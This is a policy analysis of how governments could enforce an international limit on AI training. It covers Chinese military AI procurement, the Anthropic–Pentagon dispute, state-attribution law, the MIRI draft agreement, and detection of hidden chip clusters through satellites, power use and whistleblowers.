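Firms that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but the state-owned companies received more than twice as much money. Eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state companies or research institutes with military ties. The state electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, while the most successful of the other firms, iFlytek Digital, won 20. An older CSET study also found that most suppliers of AI equipment to the military were private technology companies founded after 2010, so the pattern is not limited to these two years.

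The military published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent (the study itself gives 16). In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of military requests for proposals from the same period and found demand for AI in every domain of warfare.

Some of these suppliers are only loosely private. Sichuan Tengden, which sold a combat drone to China's missile force, counts as a firm without state ownership, but a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it and two regional governments invested heavily in it. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek sold its stake to a group whose ultimate owners included iFlytek's own executives. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of the 243 firms almost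 certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. They also had no access to secret contracts, the kind a cheating government would use.

The records suggest why firms take part. At least 3,789 organisations bid for this work, and a first contract can lead to subsidies and to better-paid work awarded without open competition. Most of these firms seem to want military business, so a government that wanted help breaking the limits might not need to compel anybody. But the contracts look nothing like a secret frontier project. At the rental prices used earlier for Nvidia's B200 chips, $170,000 buys less than a fifth of the computing needed to reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed ban. The leading private suppliers also specialise in speech recognition, satellite data and drones. The records end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous.

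### The allegations against DeepSeek and Zhipu

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The report, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), says the support went beyond letting the military download DeepSeek's public models. The official said DeepSeek appeared in military procurement records more than 150 times and had provided technology services to military research institutes. The official also accused DeepSeek of sharing user information with China's surveillance system and of seeking banned chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

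The official spoke anonymously and would not say whether the attempts to get chips had succeeded. Reuters could not verify the procurement data. DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices or its chips, and two Chinese ministries did not comment. According to a House committee report described by CyberScoop, DeepSeek is part of a state-sponsored innovation corridor in Hangzhou and has ties to the state-linked Zhejiang Lab. These ties are weak evidence of state control, since many governments fund science parks for start-ups.

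The American government has acted only partly on its suspicions. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of several agencies had approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on a trade blacklist, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. When the order became public in October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security, according to Chan (2026) in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*. The order cited concerns that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that the authorities there could access its data. These are reasons to keep government files away from the company, but they concern what the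 Chinese state could demand rather than anything it has done.

The November 2026 report by two House committees cites procurement records in which the Chinese military sought servers able to run DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models for a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The report also says that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited the Beijing headquarters of the developer Zhipu several times, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

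These facts differ a lot in how much they prove. Anybody can download an open-weight model, so the military's use of one reveals almost nothing about the developer. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen, for example, but that doesn't mean Alibaba works for Airbnb. The visits to Zhipu are better evidence because they involve the company itself, though an outside observer couldn't tell a sales meeting from a secret project. The most serious claim is that DeepSeek itself provided technology services to military research institutes, but it depends on an official who declined to be named.

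### American developers and the Pentagon

A Chinese analyst could compile a similar file on American developers, mostly from press releases. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling. Each is worth up to a thousand times the average contract awarded to the Chinese firms without state ownership. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figures leave out secret contracts and include many small jobs.

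People also move between the government and AI developers. A former director of the National Security Agency joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025, the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including OpenAI's head of product and Meta's chief technology officer. The government has also begun to buy shares in companies, and in August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

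American law gives the state some power to compel firms too. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies put government orders ahead of other customers. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. National security letters let the FBI demand certain customer records without a judge's approval, and usually forbid the company to disclose the demand. The company can challenge such a letter in court, which is the main difference from a request under China's intelligence law. Export controls can also compel a developer, as when Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order on foreign users.

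### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had already refused the Pentagon that year. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's later account of what followed. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new wording. Officials reportedly also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal from department systems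 within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech and had not given it a fair process before the designation (CNN, quoted in CDR Salamander 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude doing what the department wanted (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic then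 asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to an October report (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

The dispute between the Pentagon and the company is good evidence that a leading American developer can defy its government. The Pentagon argued in court that it could not trust the company to do as it was told, which a government that secretly controlled the firm would be unlikely to argue. The dispute is also unlikely to have been staged to fool rivals, because that would have required the cooperation of two courts, a dissenting judge and a company willing to lose its largest potential customer.

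However, the case is only limited evidence that private developers could stop a government from breaking an AI limit. Anthropic objected to two uses of its model but was willing to sell it to the military for all others. The government responded mainly by ending its purchases, so nobody has tested what would happen if it ordered an unwilling developer to train a model. A government that wanted to break a limit secretly would also need only one developer to agree, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal.

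No Chinese developer is known to have fought the military in open court. Chinese firms may be content to cooperate, or they may not dare refuse. Other founders will have noticed that in November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised China's financial regulation. The central government's power over its largest firms also makes it harder for Beijing to claim that it could not stop one of them.

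### When a company's act counts as the state's

International lawyers have a standard way to decide whether an act belongs to a state. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as binding custom. Four of the articles matter for AI developers:

- Under Article 4, a state answers for its own organs at every level, from a ministry to a city council. A training run by an army laboratory would belong to the state.
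- Under Article 5, it answers for a body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when the body uses that power. A company with a legal mandate to license other developers would act for the state when it issued a licence.
- Under Article 8, it answers for private persons who act on its instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Under Article 11, it answers for a private act that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iran did this in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the seizure of the American embassy by militant students and kept the hostages.

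Under the International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility, a state is not responsible for a company's acts merely because it owns the company. Even a wholly state-owned company is considered separate from the state unless it exercises governmental authority or the state directs the act in question.

Most disputes would depend on what "control" means in Article 8, a question two courts have answered differently. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on the contras, rebels whom the United States had funded, trained and armed against the government of Nicaragua. The court found that the rebels' crimes would count as American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the rebels committed them. Even a decisive American role in choosing their targets and planning their campaign was not enough.

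In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this too strict. The case against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, depended partly on whether Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb army. The chamber held that "overall control" of an organised armed group is enough. The state must help plan or coordinate the group's military activity as well as finance and equip it, but it need not order each operation.

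Suppose an AI limit bans training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and Tarn, an invented developer, finishes a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A state fund owns 15 per cent of Tarn, the defence ministry is Tarn's largest customer, and a government data centre rents it chips at half price. The two tests treat the possible evidence as follows.

| What a rival can prove | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
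| Only the shares, the contracts and the cheap chips | No | No |
| Officials also help plan Tarn's research and supervise its work, but nothing connects them to this run | No | Probably |
| Officials directed the banned run itself | Yes | Yes |

If the ministry had ordered the run in writing, the run would count as an act of the state without meeting either test, because Article 8 covers instructions separately. Article 5 would rarely apply, since training a model is not a governmental power. But if the state had made Tarn its licensing body and Tarn approved its own run, the approval would be an official act, even if Tarn abused its power in giving it. If the government had not known about the run but later announced that the model was a national achievement and would stay in service, the run would probably count as the state's act under Article 11.

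The two tests give different results only for the middle row, where many real developers might fall. The International Court of Justice rejected the broader test in 2007, in a case about the genocide at Srebrenica, so effective control is the safer guide to present law. The Yugoslav tribunal designed the broader test for armed groups, and nobody has settled how it would apply to a company. Under the effective control test, the published evidence on DeepSeek, Zhipu and the American developers would not be enough to treat their training runs as acts of state.

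A government could exploit this by giving Tarn all the chips it needed, avoiding written orders and never asking what the chips were for. Tarn's run could not then be attributed to the state, although the breach would still be deliberate cheating if officials knew about the run and let it continue. The state would remain answerable for its own conduct, as the United States was for arming the contras and as any state is if it neglects its duty of due diligence. An AI agreement could make this clearer by forbidding governments to fund, host or supply a banned run. A rival would then only have to prove that the state had knowingly supplied the chips, which is much easier than proving that it controlled the company.

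Drafters could go further and count every run by a partly state-owned developer as the state's own. This would remove most disputes about whether the state controlled the developer. But it would also punish an honest government that held, for example, a 15 per cent stake and had no say in what the engineers did, and governments would soon support developers through loans and contracts instead of buying shares.

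### Local officials who protect a firm

Outsiders may suspect that a government controls its firms more than it admits. But local officials can protect firms from the central government, which then has less control over them than outsiders assume.

*A Narrow Path*, the plan by Miotti and colleagues that would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, gives enforcement to national regulators who are independent of politicians and could halt training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. In China, regulators answer to the Party, and provinces and cities do much of the daily enforcement. Local leaders win promotion partly by attracting investment and raising output. A successful AI laboratory brings investment, output and prestige, and several regions already have such a company or industry. Anhui has iFlytek, and Guizhou has built much of its growth around data centres.

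A Chinese city with ties to an AI laboratory could help it exceed a treaty limit without any official deciding to break the treaty. The city might postpone an inspection until after a product launch, or let the laboratory correct its figures before they go to Beijing. The national regulator would then receive reports that looked in order while the site slowly moved past the limit. During the CFC-11 episode, local officers reportedly warned foam factories of inspections, even though those firms were much less valuable than AI developers.

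Air pollution is the usual example of this problem. In the common account of China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in industrial provinces such as Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent in its own inspectors. Economists have found good evidence of false reporting. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang analysed the daily readings that 113 Chinese cities published between 2001 and 2010, when officials earned credit for each "blue-sky day" with a pollution index of 100 or less. In about half of the cities, suspiciously few days fell just above 100.

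The part about the inspectors is less accurate. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu found that when Beijing introduced automatic monitors that sent readings straight to the central government, reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine dust and soot, immediately rose by 35 per cent. Satellite readings of haze showed no matching jump. Cities began switching to these monitors several years before the first central inspection, a trial in Hebei that started around the beginning of 2016. Much of the improvement in honesty therefore came from taking measurement away from local officials. These studies concern city-wide figures, which officials may have falsified as much to help their own careers as to protect any factory.

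Automatic monitors did not end the cheating. In 2016, local environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the air intakes of their monitoring stations. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi, people working for the head of the environmental bureau interfered with six stations about a hundred times in a year. Courts jailed officials in both cities. A foreign government could take those convictions as a sign that Beijing wanted accurate readings, since a central government involved in the scheme would have had little reason to jail the people running it.

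An AI regulator could copy the monitors by having electricity readings and chip-use records sent directly to the capital, and it could send inspectors from other provinces. Full independence from the Party is unrealistic in China, but it may not be necessary. China's civil nuclear regulators lack it too, yet they work with international inspectors and have a good reputation for competence. An agreement could also offer local authorities equipment and training, which would give foreign experts a tactful reason to see what happens on site.

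A state is in a worse legal position when its local officials protect a violator than when a private firm breaks the rules on its own. A city government is an organ of the state under Article 4, so its acts count as the state's own even when it disobeys the national government. In 1999, Arizona executed a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, despite an order from the International Court of Justice to wait. The court later held the United States responsible, although the decision was the governor's. Similarly, if a Chinese mayor hid a forbidden training run, China itself would have broken the agreement, even if Beijing had sincerely tried to keep it.

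American states might do the same for a favoured company. Dozens of them offer tax breaks to attract data centres, and a governor who had promised jobs would be reluctant to see one close. The US federal government cannot dismiss a governor the way Beijing can dismiss a mayor, and a 1997 Supreme Court ruling bars it from ordering state officials to carry out a federal regulatory programme. It would therefore need enough inspectors of its own to work without local help.

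## What a draft agreement to halt AI development asks of each government

The most detailed draft of an AI limit would give those inspectors many duties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen articles and explained each one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders argue that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. The agreement would stop progress towards such AI, perhaps for decades. The drafters admit that neither the United States nor China yet has the political will to sign it.

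The two countries would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would keep the registers and propose detailed rules. National governments would do most of the daily work.

### Seven duties and who would carry them out

Each government would have to:

1. ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10^23;
2. report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and let American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve or refuse it;
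3. find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a monitored site;
4. track new chips from the factory to those sites;
5. stop research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would improve AI chips;
6. help American and Chinese officials interview researchers and keep track of where they work;
7. protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

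Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed that threshold by accident. Under favourable assumptions, sixteen of these chips would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A hundred would reach 10^24 in less than four months. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors inside. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

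The draft cites American legal precedents but names no Chinese agencies. The table assigns each duty to the bodies whose present work comes closest.

| Duty | United States | China | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and supervise training | Commerce Department: export controls | Cyberspace Administration: registration of public AI services | No general duty to get permission before training a model at home |
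| Find clusters | Commerce Department and FBI: investigations of illegal exports | Industry ministry: licences for firms that sell data-centre services | No general duty to declare chips kept for a firm's own use |
| Move clusters | Department of Energy: experience of running secure sites | National Development and Reform Commission: energy reviews of large projects | No programme for moving chips, and no right of entry for foreign inspectors |
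| Track new chips | Commerce Department: export licences | Industry ministry and customs: oversight of chipmakers and imports | Little control over sales inside the country |
| Restrict research | Department of Energy: secrecy rules for nuclear weapons | Science and commerce ministries: research funding and limits on technology exports | No general power over civilian AI research at home |
| Interview researchers | FBI: voluntary interviews, or subpoenas in criminal cases | Ministry of State Security: power to demand cooperation | No clear right to tell foreign officials secrets |
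| Protect whistleblowers | Labor Department: complaints about retaliation | Market regulators: rewards for tips from insiders | Little protection for reporting to a foreign or international body |

### Promises to try and promises to succeed

The wording of these duties would determine whether an honest government breaks the agreement when one of its firms does. Under Article I, each state "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders. Another article uses similar words for banned research. Read literally, these clauses put a state in breach if it misses a single secret project. Elsewhere the draft requires only "reasonable efforts", for example to notice when somebody assembles loose chips into a large cluster.

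Article V of the draft agreement gives each government 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but in an appendix the search for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100s is expected to last two years. A government that followed that schedule would therefore break the agreement on day 121. A separate deadline for small clusters would fix this.

A government that discovers an illegal run must stop it and report it, but the draft offers no leniency in return. The Executive Council can respond to a violation by calling for sanctions or making the state give up chips. As a last resort, other members may sabotage or bomb a facility that they believe is working towards superintelligence. Officials who find an illegal run in their own country would therefore have good reason to stop it without reporting it. The draft could weaken that incentive by stating that a prompt report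 counts in the government's favour.

### What the law allows in each country

Congress would probably need to pass something like the 1998 act that implements the chemical weapons ban. That act lets American officials seek a warrant when a company turns inspectors away. It also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If both countries copied that clause into their AI laws, each could keep the other's inspectors out of its most suspicious buildings.

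The American government can take private property for public purposes if it compensates the owners, and Scher and colleagues suggest using this power to move chips. At 2025 prices, buying 100,000 chips from small owners would cost about $3 billion. The federal government could afford this, but Congress would have to vote for it.

Keeping American law up to date would be harder. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower a compute threshold immediately, for up to 30 days, before the Executive Council had to approve the change, but the new threshold might not bind American firms. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's members made after ratification were not enforceable American law. Congress could order a regulator to adopt each change, but companies could then challenge the regulator.

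Limits on research would raise questions about free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even at a private company. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this kind of secrecy is constitutional. The government would have a weaker argument for secrecy in AI, because thousands of people already know the main methods and use them in ordinary products.

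Chinese officials would face fewer legal obstacles at home. The state owns the main electricity grids, and regulators can already put heavy pressure on technology companies. Letting foreigners check compliance would be the bigger change. A Chinese engineer who told an American inspector about a secret data centre could face prosecution under the laws on state secrets and espionage, even if the agreement obliged China to declare the site. American secrecy laws pose a similar threat to engineers at classified sites. Both governments would have to write an exception for such disclosures into those laws and persuade their citizens to trust it.

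### Chips without a known owner

The search would start with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips or thousands of small ones.

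Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located sites holding just 15 per cent of the chips, although it searched only public sources and only for large sites.

Satellites can help find the large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, which it usually removes with cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

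Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so a site with 1,000 H100s looks like an ordinary building. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

In the best test of satellite detection, which was small, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites. An owner trying to hide a site could also make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

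Electricity use becomes less informative in the same way. AI chips draw steady power day and night, while most offices use much less after dark. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also have steady loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, so even a very large steady load doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips. A hundred H100s draw 100 kilowatts, and millions of American businesses use a similar amount.

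### What a government can see on its own soil

A foreign satellite can photograph a building's roof, measure its heat and trace its power lines. The home government can also read the electricity meter hour by hour, demand the seller's invoices, question the technicians who installed the cooling and send an inspector inside. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each search method would be for clusters of different sizes, and their ratings for a cluster of 100 H100s differ greatly between domestic and foreign searches.

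| Method | Home government | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with technicians and suppliers | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Payments to owners who hand over or store chips | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Undercover offers to buy or sell chips | Very useful | No use |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | No use | No use |

Nobody has tested the drafters' judgements in a real search. They seem reasonable, because police can run an undercover operation at home, while a foreign agency that tried it would cause a diplomatic crisis.

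Payments may matter most in China. The drafters estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. An owner might hesitate to declare smuggled chips on a register that American officials can read. Offering amnesty and cash for the chips would probably bring in more of them than threats would.

Inspecting every candidate site would take a large staff. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 100 kilowatts. At the OPCW's current pace of 200 industry inspections a year, visiting each once would take 50 to 150 years. A hundred national teams, each visiting one site per working day, could finish in about 5 to 14 months. They would still miss any cluster in a building that nobody had labelled a data centre.

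Under the draft, foreign governments could request a surprise inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each request by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. No single state has such a veto under the chemical weapons ban. Unless this rule changes, the two most important members will depend heavily on each other's domestic searches and on their own spies.

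### When a banned model needs fewer chips

If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of *r* each year, and the length of the training run stays the same, the time for the need to drop from *A* chips to *B* is:

time in years = ln(*A* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*r*)

Scher and colleagues assume that the number of chips needed for a given model falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 after about 2.1 years and 1,000 after about 4.2. A banned project that satellites could easily find today would be barely detectable in two years and would fit in an ordinary-looking building in four. After eight years it would need only 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored.

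The threefold rate comes from a study by Ho and colleagues, who used data from 2012 to 2023. Later estimates are higher. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) put overall progress at about 4.5-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the most efficient models from 2023 to 2025 at each capability level and finds a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold.

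| Yearly fall in computing needed | From 100,000 to 10,000 H100s | To 1,000 | To 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 4.5-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 5.8 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months | 3.2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 2.1 years |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which the evaluation group METR published in November 2026, casts doubt on any constant rate. It examined 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so a lower number is better. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year over the next nine months, or seven times faster.

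These data cannot confirm or refute the threefold rate, because they show how good OpenAI's models were at each date, not how much computation a fixed level of ability required. If the models improved mainly because OpenAI used more chips, that would do little for somebody with a small hidden cluster, whereas better training methods would help a great deal.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both happened. On this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the acceleration should be temporary. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on public remarks and outside guesses about OpenAI's training runs.

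Small clusters may also benefit less than the averages suggest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. Better training data may account for most of the rest, and anyone with a copy of good data can use it. Threefold still looks too slow for planning, since the later estimates are all higher. Newer chips would shrink the hidden sites further, because each replaces several H100s.

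The draft bans research to slow this fall. The drafters expect that without the ban, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were possible. The ban is hard to enforce for the opposite reason to the chip rules. There are few people to watch, but their work can leave little physical trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. A government could interview that many people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and any of them could make a breakthrough.

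### Paying attention to insiders

As sites become harder to see from outside, governments would rely more on the people who work in them. The draft protects employees, suppliers and officials who report violations in good faith, along with their families. It cancels any contract that would silence them, requires anonymous channels for reports and treats retaliation as a violation of the agreement.

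Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each insider independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting an illegal run, a site with 50 staff has a 64 per cent chance of exposure, compared with 6 per cent for a team of three. People who join a secret project together are probably loyal to each other, which would make the real chances lower.

Asylum for people who report violations has some precedent in American law. A 1949 law let in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Neither was written for people who report a company rather than a government. The draft also considers cash rewards but leaves them out, because a state might see them as payments to its citizens for betraying it. Governments could avoid that objection by rewarding only their own citizens for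 reports about domestic firms.

Existing protection for whistleblowers is patchy. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would give AI workers federal protection. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the act. In China, a 2019 government guideline promised rewards and strict protection to insiders who report serious violations, but an employee who went to a foreign inspector instead of a Chinese one could not count on that protection.

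### Domestic powers under discussion in 2026

American proposals in 2026 would give the US government some of the powers it lacks. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked it that July, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such an effort would help with verification but would not by itself give any agency authority over a training run.

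In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should make testing for the most serious risks mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. This power would come too late to enforce an agreement that bans training runs, because the models would already have been trained.

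*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

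The inside evaluators would resemble the auditors whom the MIRI draft would place in high-risk organisations, and they would provide the government with staff who understand how training works. But Amodei's plan is aimed at a few well-known companies and would not help find a hidden cluster of 100 chips. Amodei also opposes a general halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

The waiting period also shows how quickly the MIRI draft has become outdated. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously pose much danger, so governments could concentrate on training. They warned that this would change once AI could do much of the work of AI research. Companies now use their models to improve the next ones, so a government would have to check what a model is doing as well as whether anyone is training it. Scher and colleagues do not know how hard that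 would be.

Another proposal would change what governments measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would avoid the main weakness of a compute threshold, which becomes outdated as training methods improve. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. An inspector also needs access to the model to measure its loss, while a count of chips can raise suspicion before anybody has seen a model.

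None of these proposals is federal law. SB 53 covers developers that train above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's threshold for a ban, and requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to ask permission. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm outside Anthropic for Amodei's ideas. The United States and China have, however, agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, an early step in the process that the MIRI draft outlines.

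### The danger of abuse

A government that can inspect any building with 17 powerful chips, refuse a training run and keep a list of researchers could misuse those powers. It might deny permits to companies that criticise it, or call inconvenient research dangerous. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, a licensing office would have given officials another way to punish the company.

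Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates such risks but argue that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, and leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. Defining the new powers narrowly in law, using them openly and sharing control of them internationally could limit abuse.

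The comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. People who think it is distant, or that many companies would have it at once, are being asked to accept a definite loss of liberty to prevent one that may never happen. The precedents are also weaker than they look. They show that governments can obtain such powers, but American surveillance agencies have repeatedly broken the rules meant to restrain them.

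Shared control would protect companies better than individuals. If American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a training run, neither government can secretly favour its own developer. But when a researcher is interviewed, the draft lets their home state supervise "to ensure no misconduct". An official in the room could stop a foreign interviewer from bullying the researcher, but could also frighten the researcher into silence. An independent lawyer chosen by the researcher would be a better safeguard, if both governments would allow one.

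## Whether rivals can tell a failure of enforcement from state cheating

Inspections and interviews might prove that a firm had trained a banned model, but a rival state would still have to judge what the firm's government had intended. That judgement determines whether the rival should offer help, demand changes or retaliate, and the rival may have to choose before it has most of the evidence.

### How outsiders judged the earlier cases

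In most of the seven cases below no government had broken a promise, but each one left outsiders with evidence about who was responsible.

| Case | Who acted | What the government knew | Who found out, and how | Time to discovery | Could anyone undo the harm? | What settled the question of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in China | Gas producers and foam makers | Some illegal production continued | Scientists, from air samples taken abroad; then undercover campaigners | About 5 years | Mostly, though gas remains in old foam | Small profits, a late crackdown and falling emissions |
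| Aum Shinrikyo | A religious group in Japan | Police had found sarin residues | Japanese police and forensic chemists | About a year | No | The group attacked the Japanese public |
| Khan network | A scientist at a state laboratory and foreign suppliers | Disputed | American intelligence; inspectors in Iran | More than 10 years | Partly: Libya gave up its programme | Nothing has |
| Super Micro servers | Company insiders and a broker, prosecutors allege | Not public | American investigators | Charges after 29 months | No: the servers had reached China | The United States was enforcing its own rule |
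| Rented chips | Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies | Little, since the rentals were legal | Journalists | Months | No: a trained model can go home as a file | China had made no promise to break |
| LLaMA leak | An unidentified person | No sign of advance knowledge | Anyone who saw the public link | At once | No | The question did not arise |
| DeepSeek's alleged military work | A private developer | Disputed | An anonymous American official | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing has |

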